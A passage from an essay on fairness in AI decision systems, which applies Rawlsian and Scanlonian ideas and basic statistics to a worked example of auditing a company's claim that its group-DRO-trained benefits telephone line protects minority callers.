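When the rules disagreed, participants strongly favoured the product. Among those who saw the numbers with a bar chart, 165 of 216 responses matched the product and 26 the sum. Without charts, 116 matched the product and 37 the sum. People found the task difficult without charts. When both rules recommended the same proposal, they chose it in only 56 of 132 responses, compared with 97 of 132 with the bar chart.

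These results are good evidence against simply adding up benefits, but they don't support the Nash product over helping the worst off first. Every benefit in this set of scenarios was 1, 51 or 101. With three equal groups and only those values, the Nash product and leximin rank all proposals in the same order. Their rankings can differ when benefits take other values. For example, the product ranks benefits of 40, 100 and 100 above benefits of 50, 50 and 50, while maximin and leximin rank the equal proposal higher. Moore and colleagues also used scenarios with benefits anywhere from 1 to 101, where participants again favoured the product over the sum. They also report a strong preference for the product over Rawls's minimum, which fits the earlier finding that most people reject absolute priority for the worst off.

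The Nash product is contractualist in the sense that bargainers might agree to it, but it doesn't satisfy Scanlon's restriction, because it allows many small gains to outweigh one large loss. If one person's benefit is halved and 100 others each gain 1 per cent, the product is multiplied by 0.5 × 1.01^100, or about 1.35, so the change counts as an improvement. The participants were also judging what whole groups would receive, and no scenario specified how the benefits would be divided among a group's members.

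## Judging a claim that a trained model protects minorities

Most people who have to judge a worst-group objective, such as a city official or a bank's risk officer, never see the training. They have to decide whether to believe one sentence in a tender, with a number in it. That sentence may describe a different objective. *MinMax fairness* (Barsotti and Koçer, 2022) derives a standard for credit decisions from Rawls's theory. It aims to minimise a model's highest error, but defines a fair model as one that makes no more systematic errors for any subgroup than for the others. That definition requires equal error rates, which a company could achieve by serving some groups worse without helping any.

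Suppose a company sells a city an automated telephone line for housing benefit. Callers say what they need, and the line connects them to an office. The company says it trained the line with group DRO "to protect minorities". It tested the line with one call from each of 800 people, 40 from each of 20 groups defined by first language. The line sent about 20 per cent of all calls to the wrong office, and no more than 25 per cent of any group's calls. The company's previous system misdirected 35 per cent of calls from its worst-served group.

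An assessor can ask the company for five things, in this order:

| Ask for | The claim fails if |
|---|---|
| The groups and the reasons for choosing them | the company chose or merged groups after seeing results, or left out a minority it says it protects |
| Each person's losses within the worst-served group | a good average hides members who do very badly and could have done much better |
| The other models it could have released | one of them would have helped the worst-served people without burdening anyone else as heavily |
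| What everyone else gave up | others lost a great deal for a tiny gain, or the worst group improved only relative to the rest |
| Results for new people | the gain disappears, or the test is too small to show whether there was one |

### The telephone line, question by question

The assessor needs the list of groups as it stood before the test. Suppose the list had 21 groups, and the company later merged two of them because they were small, with 20 callers each. If the line misdirected two callers in one group and eight in the other, the merger would defeat the claim that the model protects minorities, because the merged group's error rate of 10/40, or 25 per cent, would hide the second group's rate of 40 per cent.

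Leaving a group out has the same effect. New York City's rules for auditing automated hiring tools, enforced since 2023, require auditors to compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. An auditor may skip the comparison for a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate. In the company's test, this exception would cover any group of fewer than 16 callers. Here, though, we assume that the company fixed its 20 groups in advance, and chose to group callers by first language because the line has to handle different accents.

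An error rate of 25 per cent is an average for the group, and some callers may be much more likely than others to reach the wrong office. Castro (2023) argues in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that measures equalising error rates between groups ensure that certain ratios hold across a population but don't equalise individuals' chances. With one test call per person, the company can't tell a caller who was unlucky from one whom the line never understands.

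The assessor asks each of the 40 members of the worst-served group to call ten times. The line again misdirects a quarter of the calls, 100 out of 400. But eight callers account for 72 of the errors, nine each, and the other 32 callers have the remaining 28. Rigobon warns that individual fairness can be difficult to measure, and nine errors in ten calls are compatible with a true error rate of about 60 to 98 per cent. Even so, bad luck can't explain the pattern, because a caller with a one-in-four chance of an error on each call would have nine or more errors in ten calls only about three times in 100,000.

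*Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that Rawls was willing to average over the whole least advantaged group, so a company that cites him can reply that it is doing the same. But that doesn't justify its choice of model to any of the eight callers for whom it had a better one.

The assessor needs a wider comparison than the one in the company's claim. In a later paper on reciprocity, Otsuka discusses Rawls's benchmark for judging whether people gain from an arrangement. Rawls measured gains from a starting point of equal division, and contrasted this with measuring them only from everyone's present position in an unjust society. The company makes the second kind of comparison when it compares the new system with its previous one. If the previous system did badly because the company had never collected recordings from this group, the fall from 35 to 25 per cent partly makes up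 for earlier neglect.

The company's records show that it also trained a model on balanced data. The assessor has the 40 callers test all three models, and the company supplies the figures for the other groups.

| Error rate, per cent | Worst-served group | Its eight worst-served callers | Its other 32 callers | All other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 35 | 50 | 31 | 16 |
| Balanced model | 27 | 40 | 24 | 17 |
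| Released model | 25 | 90 | 9 | 20 |

The released model has the lowest average error rate for the group, by two points, but it is far worse for the eight callers than either alternative. With the balanced model, each of them would have had 50 fewer errors per hundred calls, and nobody else would have had more than about 15 extra. The claim that the line protects minorities fails here, because the company improved the group's average by releasing a model that serves some of its members much worse.

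The last column shows that callers in the other groups have three more errors per hundred calls than they would have had with the balanced model. None of them has a strong complaint about this. But if everybody calls once, the 760 people in the other groups have about 23 more errors in total, while the 40 people in the worst-served group have 0.8 fewer. Contractualists disagree about whether such totals matter, and Van Gils argues in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* that followers of Scanlon could even adopt a mixed theory that doesn't limit aggregation. If an assessor reports both the change for each person and the totals, readers on either side can judge the claim.

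The last request is for results on new people. They should include some claimants who have given up on the line and now queue at the office, because *Rawlsian AI fairness loopholes* (Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2022) criticises testing only current users. Suppose the city finds 200 new members of the worst-served group, and the released model misdirects 66 of them, or 33 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 26 and 40 per cent, which is above the company's ceiling of 25 per cent.

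### How chance affects a worst-group score

The usual 95 per cent interval for an error rate p measured on n people is:

> p ± 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

For the company's 25 per cent on 40 people, that gives 0.25 ± 0.134, or roughly 12 to 38 per cent. A formula that works better for small samples gives 14 to 40 per cent. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 290 people from the group. Even if the line had made no errors for a group of 40, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

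More calls from the same people narrow the interval much less than calls from new people would. Errors cluster in particular callers, and a different sample of 40 people might include three such callers or fifteen. An interval that accounts for the differences between callers runs from about 15 to 35 per cent. If the assessor treated the 400 repeat calls as 400 separate people, the interval would wrongly shrink to between 21 and 29 per cent.

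Picking out the worst of many groups adds its own bias. Suppose 20 groups of 40 all have a true error rate of 20 per cent. Each group would have eight errors on average, but some would have more by chance, and the worst-group score is the error rate of the unluckiest group. Across many such tests, the worst measured rate would average about 32 per cent, and at least one group would measure 30 per cent or more in 84 per cent of the tests. A campaigner who called the worst-scoring group the system's victim would usually be wrong, and a developer who retrained the model to help that group would be responding to chance variation.

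By the same arithmetic, an assessor has reason to suspect the company. Its overall error rate was about 20 per cent, yet no group's measured rate was above 25 per cent. If every group's true rate were 20 per cent, only about 3 per cent of tests would show no group above 25 per cent. That share would be even smaller if the true rates varied between groups but still averaged 20 per cent.

A likely explanation is that the company used the test to choose the model. Suppose it had trained 50 versions, all with a true error rate of 20 per cent for every group, and had tested each on different callers. The typical version would have a measured worst-group error rate of about 32 per cent, but the best of the 50 would have one of about 25. The company could advertise an improvement of seven points even though no version was better than any other. Testing every version on the same callers would reduce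 the effect, because the error rates would tend to rise and fall together, but wouldn't eliminate it. Asking those callers to ring again doesn't correct for it either, because the company may have picked the version that happened to suit their voices.

The best remedy is for the company to choose the model and identify the worst-served group with one set of callers, then measure that group's error rate with another. In the example where every group's true rate is 20 per cent, the second measurement would average 20 per cent instead of 32. But the group that looked worst may not actually be the worst served, so the second test should cover every group. The assessor also has to widen the intervals to be 95 per cent confident that all 20 contain the true rates. For a measured rate of 25 per cent on 40 people, the widened interval runs from about 4 to 46 per cent, which is nearly useless. The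 city would do better to pay for more test callers than for more analysis.

When it can't get them, it can pool the estimates. Each group's measured rate moves towards the overall rate, and moves further the smaller the group:

> pooled estimate = overall rate + w × (group's rate − overall rate)
>
> w = variance of true rates between groups / (that variance + the variance due to chance)

If the groups' true rates typically differ from 20 per cent by about five percentage points, w is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.004) = 0.38 for a group of 40 callers. A measured rate of 32 per cent then gives a pooled estimate of about 25 per cent. With 400 callers, w would be 0.86 and the estimate about 30 per cent.

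Pooling gives better estimates on average, but it can hide a group that does worse than average. If a small group's true rate is 32 per cent, pooling makes it look much like the others. The assessor can use the pooled figures to compare whole systems, but should still send more test callers to any group whose unpooled rate is high. Someone also has to decide who bears the burden of proof, as Himmelreich and colleagues argued. Since the company made the claim, it seems fair to judge the claim by the upper end of the interval.

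### When every system passes and people still do badly

The city's benefit claimants also deal with landlords, banks and employers, many of whom use their own software. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that even if each system did as well as possible for the people it served worst, the worst-off people overall might not be as well off as possible.

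A two-person example shows why. Two students, Dana and Eli, receive awards in two scholarship rounds. In Round 1, the committee can give Dana 2 and Eli 5, or give each 2. In Round 2, it can give Dana 6 and Eli 2, or again give each 2. In both rounds, the student who gets less under the unequal awards receives 2 either way, so a committee that permits only inequalities that help the worse off chooses the equal awards. Dana and Eli end up with 4 each, whereas the unequal awards would have given Dana 8 and Eli 7.

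That version depends on how one reads the difference principle. Gibson (2021), writing about healthcare, sets out two readings that the philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished. On one, an inequality is unjust unless it makes the worst off better off. On the other, it is enough that the worst off could not have had more, so the committee may choose the unequal awards and the problem goes away. Changing the numbers brings the problem back on either reading:

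| | Unequal awards (Dana, Eli) | Equal awards (Dana, Eli) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2, 5 | **3, 3** |
| Round 2 | 5, 2 | **3, 3** |
| Total | **7, 7** | 6, 6 |

Maximin now strictly prefers the equal awards in each round, and both students end up with less than they could have had.

The difficulty goes beyond Rawls. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, offer a proof that no non-trivial theory of fairness can guarantee that fair distributions add up to a fair whole. Unfair distributions can also cancel out, leaving the whole fair. Wintein and Heilmann (2018), in *Theories of Fairness and Aggregation*, reply that fair distributions do add up to a fair whole under some theories, particularly those based on cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing what people produce together. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) similarly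 observes that bodies such as draft boards and organ-donation committees may each make just decisions that together cause problems for a particular group.

Rawls called the difference principle "a macro, not a micro principle". It applies to the basic structure of society, and *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) denies that he meant it to govern every algorithmic decision. Silva thinks Barsotti and Koçer move too quickly from principles for a constitution to limits on a model's outputs. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) uses "maxmin" for the general rule and treats the difference principle as one application with its own conditions.

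A company with test results can't justify maximin with the common argument that people behind a veil of ignorance would play safe and choose it. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". As Gibson explains, Rawls recommended the rule for uncertainty only in special conditions, one of which is that the people choosing don't know the probabilities. The company doesn't meet that condition, because its test results give it a fair idea of the probabilities.

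Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the best reason for applying Rawls to software anyway. He regards the basic structure as a composite of social and technical systems, which AI increasingly shapes. That composite could well include a city's benefit system, but Rawls's principle would then apply to the whole composite, and the telephone line's worst-group score measures only one part of it.

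*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), the published response to Franke, also holds that applying the principle locally isn't enough to make society fair. It suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income might do more. That may be true of poverty, but a basic income wouldn't connect the eight callers to the right office, and somebody would still have to decide whether the city should buy the line.

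Scanlon's test is better suited to that decision, because it applies to single acts. It also does well in the revised scholarship example. In Round 1, Dana loses 1 if the committee chooses the unequal awards, and Eli loses 2 if it chooses the equal ones. Eli's complaint is larger, so pairwise comparison favours the unequal awards. In Round 2 the students' places are reversed, and both finish with 7. But pairwise comparison doesn't guarantee good results over a series of choices. It favoured each of the hundred software updates described earlier, which together raised 400 people's losses elevenfold to give others tiny gains.

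Scanlon's test adds a reason to look at people's whole lives, because burdens on the same person count together. Suppose claimants face three systems, each of which wrongly turns away 20 per cent of the people it should accept. If the errors are independent, all three systems turn away 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of those people. If the same people fail every time, the figure is 20 per cent. The three worst-group scores could be the same in both cases. Someone whom all three systems turned away could easily reject a principle that allowed each company to ignore the other companies' systems.

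So the test isn't open to the objection that Rawls's principle applies only to whole societies, but an assessor still can't see the burden that accumulates across systems by looking at one system's results. The city can at least ask which other automated systems its claimants have to use, and test those with the same eight callers. If one of them also checks identity by voice, the callers may well be failing there too.

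### What the company could tell the eight callers

Rawls defended the difference principle by asking what one could say to each party. In a passage that Gibson quotes, Rawls says that a less favoured person can accept another's advantages because they improve his own prospects. The more favoured person may have less than he might have had, but Rawls answers that his well-being also depends on other people's cooperation, which he can ask for only on reasonable terms. A worst-group score is a rule about who gets how much. Gibson concludes that the difference principle cannot be reduced to a set of such rules, because it expresses a commitment to arrangements that are justifiable to every party.

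Suppose one of the eight callers asks why the city uses a line that sends her to the wrong office nine times out of ten. The company can tell her that her language group has a lower average error rate than under any other model. That is true of the callers it tested, but it justifies her burden by other people's gains, which the individualist restriction rules out. The restriction would allow the company to answer that every alternative would have left somebody else with a stronger complaint than hers. The company can't say that, because the balanced model would have spared her far more errors than it would have added for anyone else.

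An assessor can check whether a company's justification for its model depends on aggregate benefits by asking the company to write it without totals or averages. If that leaves no reason the company could give the worst-served person, the model may still be a sensible purchase, but the company can't claim to have justified it to her.

Scanlon's test is strictly about what people could reasonably reject, so a company could apply it without speaking to anybody, but it would probably get the answer wrong. The error rate counts every misdirected call equally, even though one caller may lose ten minutes and another may miss a deadline and be evicted. Unlike the company, the second caller knows what a misdirected call could do to her, and she may also know of an alternative the company never considered, such as letting callers press a key to reach a person.

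Several writers on AI therefore treat justification as a separate requirement. Gabriel argues that AI systems that help to run the basic structure must meet a standard of public justification. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats an equal right to justification as one of three components of fairness, along with fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle. In healthcare, Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a procedure called accountability for reasonableness, in which those who set priorities publish their reasons and hear appeals. Heinrichs argues that research on algorithmic fairness shows this procedure needs amending. It could fall short in the telephone line example, because the company might publish honest reasons and wait for appeals without ever learning about the eight callers, who could each assume that they had pressed or said something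 wrong.

The company would have to look for them, tell them what it found, and give someone the authority to act on their replies by changing the model or connecting them to a human operator. It would also have to give them another way to complain, since the line would send most of their complaints to the wrong office.
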